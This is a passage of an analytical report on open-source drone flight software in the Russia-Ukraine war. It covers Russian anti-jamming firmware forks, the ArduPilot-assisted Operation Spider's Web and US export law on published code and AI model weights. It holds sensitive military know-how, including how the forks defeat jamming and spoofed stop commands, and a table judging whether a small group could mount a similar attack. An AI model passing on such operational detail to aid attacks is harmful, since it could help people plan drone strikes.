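All of the recent figures come from Ukrainians, who have reasons to impress allies with their own output and alarm them with Russia's, but the figures are consistent with one another. In January 2026, *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*, by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026), put the country's capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year. In October, the defence ministry reported that drone deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). The Australian Army Research Centre gives a total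 of 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025, but it may have confused this with a forecast by OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, of 4.5 million drones of all types, including a little over two million FPVs.

The drones are used up almost as fast as factories make them. Ukrainian forces went through about 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, by the Australian centre's count. Supply still fell short. OSW estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) that Ukrainian soldiers logged 1.8 million mission results in the military's DELTA software in September 2026. That total presumably covers other kinds of drone too. The security council attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones.

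Open-source software sped up the FPV drone's arrival at the front, probably by many months, but two industrial states at war would hardly have gone without FPV drones for long. The Linux Foundation values Betaflight's code at $98 million. Either government could have paid for a closed equivalent with a few per cent of one year's spending on FPV drones, which comes to $2.4 billion for eight million drones at $300 each. In 2022, though, neither had time to develop one, and a Ukrainian workshop that wanted to copy the attack on the hut could download a tested flight program the same evening.

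### What the Russian forks changed

The best documented Russian fork came from a group that originally collected donations for soldiers. The group began modifying ExpressLRS in 2024. That August it named the result TLRS, said to stand for "Totalitarian LRS", and numbered it 5.2. It released the tenth version almost a year later.

Most of the changes were responses to jamming. During 2023 jammers shrank from truck-sized equipment to devices weighing between 1 and 30 kilograms, and specialists learned to identify the frequencies that enemy drones used, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. ExpressLRS was already hard to jam. In 2024 the Ukrainian company Obriy Miltech had trouble jamming it with equipment that could largely suppress other links, according to Wikipedia. But if a drone keeps to the civilian bands, the enemy knows in advance which frequencies to jam. TLRS let pilots choose from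 a much wider range. The legal limit on frequencies was written into public code, so a programmer could remove it, although the drone still needed a radio and antenna that worked on the new frequency.

Ukrainian operators had also learned to imitate the pilot, sending Russian drones false commands that stopped the motors in mid-air or flipped the aircraft upside down. In June 2022, Appleby (2022) had reported in *Technical Advisory* that a stranger with an ordinary compatible transmitter could take over a receiver running one of the early versions of ExpressLRS. It is unclear whether the Ukrainians used that flaw, but they could read the code that Russian pilots depended on, which is a drawback of open software for an army. The TLRS group claims to have replaced the channel-hopping method with its own, which would force Ukrainian specialists to work it out from intercepted signals or captured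 drones.

The group also changed the failsafe. When a drone loses its link, a racing pilot wants the motors to stop, but the pilot of an armed drone wants it to keep flying because it might get through the jamming. TLRS lengthened the delay before the failsafe acted and disabled the command that stops the motors in flight, so that a Ukrainian operator could no longer send a fake one.

After arming the drone, which makes its motors live, the Russian pilot could no longer switch them off either, and some people were injured as a result. KKrVA gives no number. The original failsafe had protected anyone near the drone, including its crew, and the developers gave up that protection to keep more drones in the air.

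The group says it has stopped work on TLRS, though Russian units probably still get copies through the messaging app Telegram. It has continued to develop TBF, or "Totalitarian Betaflight", which is also meant to keep a drone flying without a link. Version 7.7, released on 16 December 2025, reportedly warns the pilot when the drone receives a stop command, because that means a Ukrainian electronic warfare team is nearby. Other functions let a pilot change the video frequency in flight, or hide on-screen information that could reveal where the drone took off.

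The Swedish sergeant knew of at least 25 such builds, not counting Ukrainian ones, and found that about four had regular updates in 2025. INAV, an open-source program that adds planned routes to similar drones, also has a "totalitarian" version.

### What the original projects and manufacturers could do

Like ArduPilot's developers, the developers of Betaflight and ExpressLRS could not withdraw permission for any of this. ExpressLRS has used lawyers to defend its name. ExpressLRS (2025) announced that on 15 December 2025, the day before TBF 7.7 appeared, they had sent a final demand to a person who had applied for the ExpressLRS trademark and held a web address containing the name. Supporters had given more than $20,000 towards the dispute. A trademark claim can stop somebody from passing off a product as ExpressLRS, but it would not have stopped the makers of TLRS, who had already chosen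 a different name.

In November 2025, the American company Ewing Aerospace also released BlueLRS, an open-source platform based on ExpressLRS, and advertised the security and traceability that "defense operators" demand (Ewing Aerospace, 2025).

Some hardware makers object too. iFlight (2024), which makes racing drones, says it opposes their use in combat and does not sell to countries at war, but it cannot control firmware that soldiers get from a Telegram channel.

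### How domestic is Russia's "domestic" firmware?

On 27 March 2026, a Russian drone technician with the call sign "Mechanic" told the state news agency TASS that all Russian FPV drones had domestic firmware. The technician called the software on both the receiver and the flight controller "our own development" and said Ukraine's was weaker (*All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware*).

Eight days later the Russian website www1.ru announced a new domestic configurator for Betaflight on FPV drones. Technicians use a configurator to change a drone's settings. Russian enthusiasts had built this one with a military unit called Hugin, according to the site's *Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* (2026). It would also work with TBF 8, which the developers were still finishing. "Domestic" meant that Russians had written the configurator, which was an addition to a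 program with thousands of other contributors.

If "Mechanic" meant similar software, the claim is partly true. Russians wrote the changes that help a drone survive Ukrainian jamming, which may be the changes that matter most to a pilot, but the rest of the code came from hobbyists. Some Russian manufacturers may have written firmware from scratch, and comparing code from captured drones with the public versions would show how much is original. The word "all" is harder to believe, because a technician in Melitopol could hardly know what every unit was flying, especially when units could choose from at least 25 builds.

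### The race to update

Both armies could start from the same free code, so its openness gave neither a lasting advantage. They competed on how quickly they could change the code.

On the Russian side, the group behind TLRS and TBF published updates every month and sometimes every two weeks. It also knew which version worked best in which area, so soldiers were evidently reporting back. The official Betaflight project plans two full releases a year, in June and December, according to Oscar Liang's *Betaflight 2025.12 (4.6) New Features & Improvements*. That gives hobbyists months to find mistakes before the next release. Soldiers whose drones have started crashing need a fix sooner, but the injuries from TLRS suggest that releasing updates without that testing time can be dangerous.

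Telegram made much of this possible. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the region, describes Russian channels that connect inventors and donors directly with units at the front, outside the normal chain of command. The arrangement is quick but wasteful, because groups duplicate one another's research and produce equipment of uneven quality. About 20 of the roughly 25 builds were not getting regular updates, so a soldier who installed one of those may have been relying on software designed to counter older jammers.

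Ukraine's system has closer ties between soldiers and companies. *User Innovation in Military Drone Development* (Berthelsen and Hartmann, 2026) examines it using press coverage and published reports. Conscription put programmers and engineers into front-line units, where they could see problems and knew how to fix them. Commanders tolerated experiments, and workshops near the front helped soldiers without technical training. Manufacturers joined soldiers' discussion groups, placed staff in units and hired veterans, then mass-produced what worked. Berthelsen and Hartmann warn against attributing too much of this to improvisation and "open source practices". Free code would have been of little use without people who could change it and manufacturers who listened to them.

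Claims about Ukraine's exact speed are less well supported. A commentary in Defense Daily says updates must reach the front within 48 to 72 hours, which sounds more like a target than a measurement. The American official Trent Emeneker, whose programme is copying the Ukrainian method, told UNITED24 Media that its feedback loops are "incredibly fast". GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russia as slower to innovate but quick to mass-produce proven ideas. The TLRS group's fortnightly updates do not quite fit that description, perhaps because volunteers can change firmware much faster than a defence ministry can change a production line. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* finds that Russia now adapts even its long-range Geran attack drones in weeks.

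In early 2026, Ukraine was still ahead on one function, which indicated to its pilots the direction enemy interference was coming from. The Swedish sergeant knew of no Russian equivalent. Ukrainian companies also sell hardware for the problem that TBF addresses in firmware. Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones* describes an add-on that, like Auterion's software, can finish an attack after the link is lost.

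Any such lead is brief. Kostiuk and colleagues caution that tactical lessons about drones and jamming can be out of date within weeks. The biggest recent change, the spread of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, had little to do with code. These drones can't be jammed, but the cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to control. Ukraine experimented with them from 2022 but struggled to produce enough, and Russia increased production sharply from November 2024. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports that Russia needed Chinese suppliers to do so. Russia scaled up first because it was better at manufacturing, and channel-hopping software made no difference.

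A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv reported in autumn 2025 that the Russian forces facing it still relied mostly on radio-controlled FPV drones because too few operators had trained on fibre-optic ones, according to ISW, an American institute that tracks the war. Fibre-optic drones also need flight firmware, which may help explain why the Russian group dropped TLRS and kept TBF.

Hobbyists keep improving that firmware at their own expense. Betaflight's December 2025 release added functions that automatically hold a drone's position and height. Oscar Liang, who reviews equipment for FPV pilots, called them the most exciting addition. Russian programmers were soon exploring how an attack drone could use automatic height control, and Ukrainian programmers could download the same release.

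## Operation Spider's Web: how much the autopilot contributed

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine used FPV drones to attack Russian bomber bases in what it called Operation Spider's Web, probably the best-known military use of ArduPilot. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An FPV drone's battery lasts only minutes, so the drone normally has to take off within a few kilometres of its target. The service therefore had trucks carry the drones close to the bases before launch.

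### Eighteen months of preparation

The service's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said in a briefing that the work began in November 2023 (Stars and Stripes, 2025). At first the service wanted agents to launch drones from secluded places near the airfields. It decided that this would not do enough damage, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

The new plan relied on a Ukrainian couple who had been living in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Artem Tymofeyev was a DJ and his wife Kateryna was a tattoo artist. They passed vetting that included a polygraph test, then set up a haulage business, bought trucks and hired local drivers. The drivers also carried other cargo, which made the business look genuine, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. The couple assembled 150 drones and eight wooden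 cabins, each with a hidden space under a roof that opened by remote control. Solar panels and batteries kept the drones charged. Russia did not allow such equipment into the country, so the service bribed customs officers.

The plan nearly failed at least once. A driver noticed that a cabin roof had shifted, found the drones and phoned Tymofeyev, who said the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The driver believed this and repaired the roof.

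The service meant to hit five bases. Mediazona (2025), a Russian news outlet, reported that the truck bound for Ukrainka, in the far east, caught fire on the road and that its driver, Vasily Pytikov, died. The other trucks stopped near Belaya, Olenya in the Arctic, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in western Russia. Their roofs opened and 117 drones took off. The other 33 of the 150 drones are roughly one truck's load, so most of them probably burned in Pytikov's truck.

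### Forty-one aircraft, or about twenty

Ukraine's own figures vary. The Security Service of Ukraine put the total at 41 aircraft and wrote in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that most were beyond repair. President Zelensky said half were, according to Meduza's *Kyiv’s patsies* (2025), which also gives Russia's position that it lost no aircraft. Stars and Stripes quotes Ukrainian security officials as saying that 12 were destroyed. A senior NATO official put the number destroyed at 10 to 13, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). Two American officials gave Reuters lower numbers than Ukraine claimed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects counts by independent analysts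 who studied satellite images and drone video.

| Who counted | Hit or damaged | Destroyed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | From 12 to "most" | Stars and Stripes, Security Service of Ukraine |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | 10 to 13 | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| American officials | About 20 | 10 or 11 | bne IntelliNews |
| Analysts using satellite images | – | 12 to 15, some of them perhaps only badly damaged | The Insider |
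| Analysts using drone video | 22, possibly 23 | – | The Insider |
| Russia | Some | None | Meduza |

The estimates of destroyed aircraft mostly agree. Russia's claim is wrong, because the satellite photographs in TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* show the remains of seven bombers at Belaya alone. Some analysts count eight there because they think Russia replaced or cleaned up one scorched Tu-95 between 2 and 4 June.

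The larger disagreement is about aircraft that the drones hit but did not destroy. The service's video shows drones striking a radar plane at Ivanovo and several bombers at Dyagilevo, but satellite images show no significant damage at either base. The charges may have failed to explode or made holes too small to see from space. The public evidence best fits about 20 aircraft hit and a dozen destroyed, and nobody has published images that support the figure of 41.

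That is roughly one aircraft destroyed for every ten drones launched. The loss was still severe for Russia, which cannot replace the bombers because production ended in the early 1990s. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so all 117 drones cost at most $117,000. The trucks, the bribes and 18 months of staff time must have cost far more.

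### How certain the identification of ArduPilot is

The security service's statement about its footage does not mention ArduPilot. Others identified the software from the videos. Rudra, in *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*, says the videos make its use clear but does not explain which detail shows it. CSIS and Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) treat its use as a fact. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher whose company develops cheap autonomous drones, is more careful, writing in *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025) only that the footage "suggests" ArduPilot.

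None of these sources reports examining a captured drone. The trucks blew up after the launch, which CSIS interprets as a way of keeping the technology from Russian investigators. Anderson's comment that the software was ArduPilot is a little further evidence, though it's unclear whether he recognised it himself or had read about it.

The service therefore very likely used ArduPilot, though this is unconfirmed. ArduPilot also suits the way the drones flew. The videos cannot show how much the service had changed the code, or whether all 117 drones ran it.

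### Preset routes, then human pilots

Some early commentary described the drones as fully autonomous, finding and attacking the bombers without human help. The security service encouraged this impression by writing of "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms", although the same sentence mentions manual control by operators. The service also said that some drones used AI to switch to a planned route when they lost their signal. ArduPilot can follow a stored list of coordinates without any AI, so this may have been an ordinary autopilot function described as AI.

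Weaver found no evidence of full autonomy and several signs that humans flew the drones. The drones in the longer videos flew at about 10 metres per second, although their frames could reach 40. One landed on a bomber's wing. They also took off at intervals, whereas an autonomous swarm could have launched 20 at once and left the defenders no time to react. If no human had to steer, the service would have done better with fixed-wing drones, which are harder to control by hand but fly much further on the same battery.

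Weaver concludes that ArduPilot flew each drone along preset points and that a pilot took over at the last one. This is consistent with Maliuk's statement that each pilot had an assigned aircraft, a model of the terrain and a route to the target.

AI may have helped the pilots aim. The service had studied old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums to find their weak points, and CSIS thinks the service probably trained image-recognition software on them. But CSIS acknowledges that no one has publicly confirmed AI-controlled strikes. The pilots had also seen plans of the aircraft, so they could have found the weak points by eye.

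The type of radio link matters for judging how much the autopilot contributed, but Maliuk would say only that there were several types. Weaver infers from the clean digital picture that the drones used Russian mobile phone networks, and CSIS states this as fact. An early article, the University of Bath's *Ukraine drone strikes on Russian airbase reveal any country is vulnerable*, describes pilots in ground stations parked nearby. That is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian account, in which all the agents had left Russia and the pilots sat together at a command post.

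Video sent over such a distance arrives late. The delay is secret, but if it was half a second, a drone moving at 10 metres per second was five metres ahead of the position on the pilot's screen. At 40 metres per second it would have been 20 metres ahead, and a pilot aiming for a fuel tank would probably have missed. The delay would explain why the drones flew slowly, and it also explains why the pilots needed more than a basic flight controller. ArduPilot can keep a drone level, on course and at the right height between commands, so a late command makes the flight less accurate but doesn't cause a crash.

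### What else the operation needed

CSIS attributes the success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics. The security service credits a combination of human agents and technology. An intelligence agency would be expected to emphasise this, but the list of requirements supports it. The judgements in the last column are rough and apply to a group without state support.

| Requirement | How Ukraine met it | Could a small group? |
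|---|---|---|
| Secret planning | About 18 months, with only a few people knowing the whole plan | Yes, for a much smaller attack |
| Smuggling | A front company, warehouses and bribed officials | In part |
| Drivers | Hired locally, secretly screened and told nothing | It could hire them but hardly screen them |
| Communications link | Several types, details secret | Perhaps, if the link used public phone networks |
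| Explosives | A mixture developed for this operation | Probably only something weaker |
| Pilots | Some of the best in the service, with months of extra training | Only with experienced recruits or instructors |
| Autopilot | Probably ArduPilot | Yes, by downloading it |

The Islamic State also used front companies and false names, and the FLA in Mali reportedly got its first pilots from a 30-day course. A small group might therefore manage most of these things individually, but it could hardly obtain all of them at once and keep the plan secret for a year and a half. A group that attacked an unguarded target in its own country would need far less, because it would have no border to cross and a weaker explosive might be enough.

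The deception harmed the drivers. Besides Pytikov's death, four drivers spent more than 15 months in detention on charges that could have brought decades in prison. A Moscow court released them on 16 September 2026 after prosecutors conceded that the evidence was insufficient. According to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026), the case remains open and the men have to stay in Moscow, away from their families.

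Russia had several chances to stop the attack by physical means. An honest customs officer could have held the batteries, the driver who found the drones could have called the police, and shelters could have protected the bombers. Some countermeasures are impractical or disruptive. Weaver notes that Russian ports handle the equivalent of more than six million standard containers, so searching them all is impossible, and that truck inspections after the attack reportedly caused huge traffic jams. Cutting off mobile networks near bases would also cut off residents. ArduPilot's developers, whose own rules forbid helping with weapons, had no chance to intervene because nobody needed to ask them for anything.

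### What would have replaced ArduPilot

If ArduPilot alone had not existed, the service could have used PX4, which also flies planned routes and has failsafes. INAV, which adds routes to racing-type drones, might have been good enough. Adapting either would have taken some work, but the service had 18 months and could have done it while the couple in Chelyabinsk built up their business. Betaflight would have been a poor choice because it normally treats the pilot's stick movements as turning rates, which makes a drone hard to control when the video is delayed. It also did not get its automatic height and position functions until that December.

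It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had published any autopilot. Ukraine would have had to buy or write a closed one. It would have needed only a program that could fly a quadcopter a few kilometres, hold it steady and cope with late commands, not the rest of ArduPilot, such as its support for submarines and sailing boats. A service that could develop its own explosive and communications system could probably have produced such a program in the time available. But the program would have been tested for far fewer hours, and a hidden fault could have brought down many of the drones during the attack. To avoid this, Ukraine might have postponed the attack or used fewer drones.

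Open autopilots as a whole probably saved Ukraine months of engineering and made the drones more reliable, but the attack would have been possible without them. ArduPilot's own marginal risk, the harm it added beyond what the alternatives allowed, was close to zero because PX4 was available. These judgements are based on the software's general history, since Ukraine's security service has revealed almost nothing about its engineering.

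A small group would have depended on open code much more than Ukraine did, because it could not have commissioned its own autopilot. Without an open-source autopilot, it would have had to use shop-bought drones flown by pilots close to the target, as the Islamic State did. It could still have attacked, but its members would have been more likely to be caught.

### What ArduPilot's creators expected

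Two of ArduPilot's creators publicly expressed astonishment. Jason Short wrote, in a post that Hamill quotes, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome." He also wrote that the drones had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, which is more than even Ukraine claimed. Chris Anderson posted that 18 years after its creation ArduPilot was "destroying large parts of the Russian air force", according to Rudra.

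A few lines on social media are limited evidence of what people thought in 2007 or 2009, but these are believable. At the time, the software was for model planes. The project's later rule against weapons shows that by 2018 its developers expected some people to arm their aircraft. Short was surprised by the attack's scale and target. Someone reviewing the 2009 code for risks might have thought of a model plane with a small bomb. They would have had little reason to think of trucks with opening roofs, video over a phone network or a war between Russia and Ukraine, because none of these had anything to do with the code.

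## Export law and published software, from flight code to model weights

Export law strictly controls many finished drones but hardly restricts free flight software, because most governments exclude software that anyone can already obtain. Ukraine's security service did not need an export licence to download ArduPilot, and a Russian drone workshop does not need one either. An American company would normally need one to sell a long-range drone to either of them. When AI developers began to publish powerful models, the same exclusion applied to the weights.

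### Two sets of US rules

Export controls restrict which goods, services, technology, information and money may cross a border (Cremean, 2026). Under US rules, emailing a controlled file abroad is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign colleague in California, even though nothing physically leaves the country.

Two US departments administer the main export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related equipment on the US Munitions List. Items exclusively under the State Department's rules are not subject to the EAR, according to BIS's copy of the regulations, so a careful developer checks the Munitions List first.

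Under section 734.7 of the EAR, in the version current in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified software is "published", and therefore outside the EAR, once somebody has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include release through libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone may buy and websites that anyone may visit, as well as sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal in the hope of publication. ArduPilot and PX4 qualify because their licences, GPLv3 and BSD respectively, don't limit who may receive a copy or pass it on. An autopilot that a company gives to customers under a confidentiality agreement does not qualify.

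The arms regulations have a similar rule under a different name. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, they control "technical data", which includes software directly related to a weapon, but exclude information in the "public domain". Here that term means published and generally accessible, rather than its usual meaning of free of copyright. The text on govinfo (2020) has almost the same exclusion under an older section number, so the principle has been stable for years.

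The State Department's list of ways to publish is more old-fashioned and begins with newsstands and bookstores, as Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* shows. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)*, a short guide for researchers, also counts websites without access controls and releases authorised by the US government. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* notes that the two sets of rules share an idea but differ on how information can become public.

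That difference matters to anyone posting something for the first time. The EAR expressly treat posting on a public website as publication. The State Department has long held that uploading weapons data without permission does not free it from control. In 2015 it proposed a new definition of "public domain" that would have made this explicit, but it never adopted the definition, so the question remains open.

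### The international software notes

Members of two international groups coordinate their lists of export-controlled items. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 members and covers missiles and long-range drones. Russia belongs to both. Neither group can punish anyone, and each member applies the lists through its own law.

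Both lists contain a General Software Note. The Wassenaar note exempts software in the public domain, meaning software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright restrictions do not disqualify a program, so copyleft software can still qualify. The note also exempts most retail software that anyone can buy and install without much help.

The MTCR note is similar, but it applies only to general-purpose, mass-market software. Millions of people can download ArduPilot, but a strict official might say that navigation software for aircraft is neither general-purpose nor mass-market. That could be a problem because the MTCR is the reason the United States has special controls on civilian drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, and ArduPilot can navigate a plane that far. BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) partly relaxed those controls for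 allies. The American exclusion isn't limited to general-purpose, mass-market software, which is probably why the question has caused ArduPilot's developers little trouble.

### An autopilot repository, step by step

An American developer who maintains a public repository of flight code would have to check American export law. A contributor in Australia or Germany would have to check the law of their own country, and sometimes American law as well.

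| What the developer does | Does US export law restrict it? |
|---|---|
| Posts ordinary flight code where anyone can download it | No |
| Fixes a fault in the public code that a foreign soldier reported | Generally no |
| Emails a copy to a drone company in an embargoed country | Possibly, under sanctions |
| Sends a private fork to a foreign customer | Depends on the fork, the customer and the country |
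| Adapts the code to a foreign army's armed drone | Almost certainly, even if the original code is public |
| Posts new swarming code that fits the Munitions List | Possibly, because the first release may need permission |

A developer who posts code publicly doesn't have to know who downloads it, because the posting is not an export to any particular person. Contact with particular people is riskier. Stony Brook University warns that sending even public information to a sanctioned country may require a licence. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen maintainers with Russian connections, citing legal compliance, although Russians could still download the kernel.

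The published exclusion does not cover private additions to a fork. If a developer adds a function and sends it only to one customer, that function is unpublished, and its classification depends on what it does. Code from the public repository remains public.

The law changes most when a developer helps a foreign military directly. The Munitions List covers armed drones and drones specially designed to carry military equipment. It also covers "defense services" directly related to them, such as helping a foreign army to design, modify, test or repair one. The public-domain rule exempts information but not assistance, and the State Department has taken the view that advice can be a defence service even if it draws only on public sources. An American who tunes ArduPilot for a foreign army's bomber drone may therefore need a licence, even though the army could have downloaded the program and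 read the manual without one.

ArduPilot's rule against weapons work happens to keep its American contributors away from this danger. When the project refused to discuss electronic warfare on its forum, it also avoided any argument about whether a detailed answer would count as a defence service. A company such as Auterion, which wants to do such work, must get any licences the law requires.

### How the Munitions List treats swarms

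Software that keeps a quadcopter level is not on the Munitions List. Category VIII(h)(12) of the list comes closer to what researchers and hobbyists write. In the July 2026 eCFR text, it covers flight control and vehicle management systems for unmanned aircraft "with swarming capability".

The entry describes drones that interact with each other without human input, avoid collisions, fly in formation and can adapt in real time to changes in their surroundings or in the threats they face. If the drones are armed, it also includes coordinating their targeting. The entry's wording is poor, and a lawyer could argue about whether an armed system has to do all of these things or only coordinate targeting. It is clearer that flying several drones at once is not enough to meet the description.

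Most so-called swarms fall outside this definition. In a typical light show, each drone follows a preplanned route. The roughly 25 drones that separatists sent against Gao airport in Mali did not need to communicate with one another, and neither did the drones in Operation Spider's Web, which each had a pilot. The 50 ArduPilot planes that the US Naval Postgraduate School flew together in 2015 are a harder case, because the answer depends on whether the planes adjusted to one another by themselves or only followed separate instructions.

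The swarming entry has no exception for civilian purposes. It depends on capability, so a system that coordinated 20 search-and-rescue drones over a forest fire could qualify if it did everything in the definition. Some neighbouring entries, such as the one for mission computers, apply only to equipment "specially designed" for listed aircraft. An adjacent entry covers flight controls that automatically change a drone's path to reduce the risk from hostile threats. An ordinary failsafe that flies a drone home after it loses its signal presumably doesn't qualify, because it responds to signal loss rather than a hostile threat.

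Software directly related to a listed system is technical data, but people can share it if it is already in the public domain. The first person to publish it is in a more difficult position, because the State Department holds that posting it without authorisation does not put it in the public domain. A paper that gives the equations for how birds flock should be safe, since the regulations also exclude general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in universities. A finished program that a student could load onto ten drones is less certain. A cautious university would ask the State Department before publishing one, but a hobbyist might not know that the entry exists.

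### Why governments exclude published software

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one and sued when the government required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but by then the government was loosening its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code.

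Research is another reason for the EAR's exclusion. American universities have many foreign students and professors, and it would be absurd to require a licence for every conversation about a published algorithm. That is why the exclusion also covers drafts that researchers send to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers.

Export controls on published software also tend to fail. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, despite the controls. Its supporters later printed the source code as books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

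Encryption software is a partial exception. Some of it remains subject to the EAR even after publication unless its source code meets certain conditions. Most open-source projects can now meet these easily, and only unusual encryption methods require a notice to the government. ArduPilot can sign its radio messages to show who sent them, but a signature does not hide the contents, so this exception hardly affects it.

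### The exception for printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for the Liberator, a mostly 3D-printed pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to remove them, but copies were already on file-sharing sites. The group sued on free-speech grounds, and in 2018 the government agreed to let it publish. Several states sued to block the agreement.

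In January 2020, when the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, Commerce added an exception to section 734.7. Under it, software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, stays under the EAR if somebody posts it online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

The exception covers only files that are on the internet and that a machine can use with little further human skill. A book about gunsmithing is still published information, and so is a drawing that a machinist has to interpret. Commerce apparently wanted to control files that machines can readily turn into weapons without controlling everything people write about guns.

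The exception shows that officials can narrow the published exclusion by regulation, without a new law from Congress. They could write a similar paragraph for ready-made firmware that coordinates armed drones, or for model weights. Both are also files a machine can use immediately. But the Liberator had been public for more than six years when Commerce wrote the exception. The rule gives American websites a reason not to host such files, but it can't do much about copies on foreign sites or private hard drives.

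### NTIA's advice and the January 2025 rule

By 2023 some policymakers wanted to know whether open model weights needed an exception too. The president asked for advice in an order, and NTIA recommended in a July 2024 report against restricting the weights for the time being. NTIA thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by limiting access to weights.

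The advice was reasonable, but it depended on someone doing the monitoring, and the evidence could still come too late for models already public.

On 13 January 2025, six months after the report, the Biden administration announced the first US export control on model weights themselves. The rule was mainly about advanced chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, but the rule did not cover published weights.

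*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, explains that the new control covered only a narrow class of models and left most open-source AI development alone. A company could have needed a licence to place a secret copy of its weights in a data centre abroad, where it could guard them, but not to publish them. The essay takes its name from this result.

The rule also strengthened the effect by exempting closed models less powerful than the best published one. Restricting a model's weights makes little sense if anyone can download a better model. The exemption also meant that each more powerful open release would have freed some closed models from control, including a competitor's.

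This was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The formal repeal came 18 months later, in November 2026, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

BIS (2026) announced the replacement rule, which covers computing power, on 15 November as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. It took effect four days later. Data centres with advanced American chips may now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow the training of models,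 including models that developers plan to publish.

### Eighteen days of control over a closed model

Between the two rules, the government showed how quickly it could restrict a model whose weights were secret. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement also covered foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called the extension of controls to models and access to them unprecedented.

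Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the end of the order to 30 June. Lutnick wrote in a second letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

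The order's legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that one of the provisions the department cited covers military intelligence in only some countries, including Russia and China, but the order restricted foreigners from every country. The essay suggested that the exclusion for published software might have given Anthropic "a plausible out". Presumably Anthropic would argue that the exclusion covers subscriptions open to anyone, and that it had offered the models to the general public. A judge might reply that subscribers received only the models' answers, not the models themselves.

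If Anthropic had published the weights in May, a similar letter would have had much less effect. The government might still have punished the company or stopped it from helping foreign users, but people would have kept their copies.

Later that summer, American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models because of alleged distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a rival's. An August article in Tech Policy Press describes the industry campaign against these restrictions. The article calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

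### China's draft of October 2026

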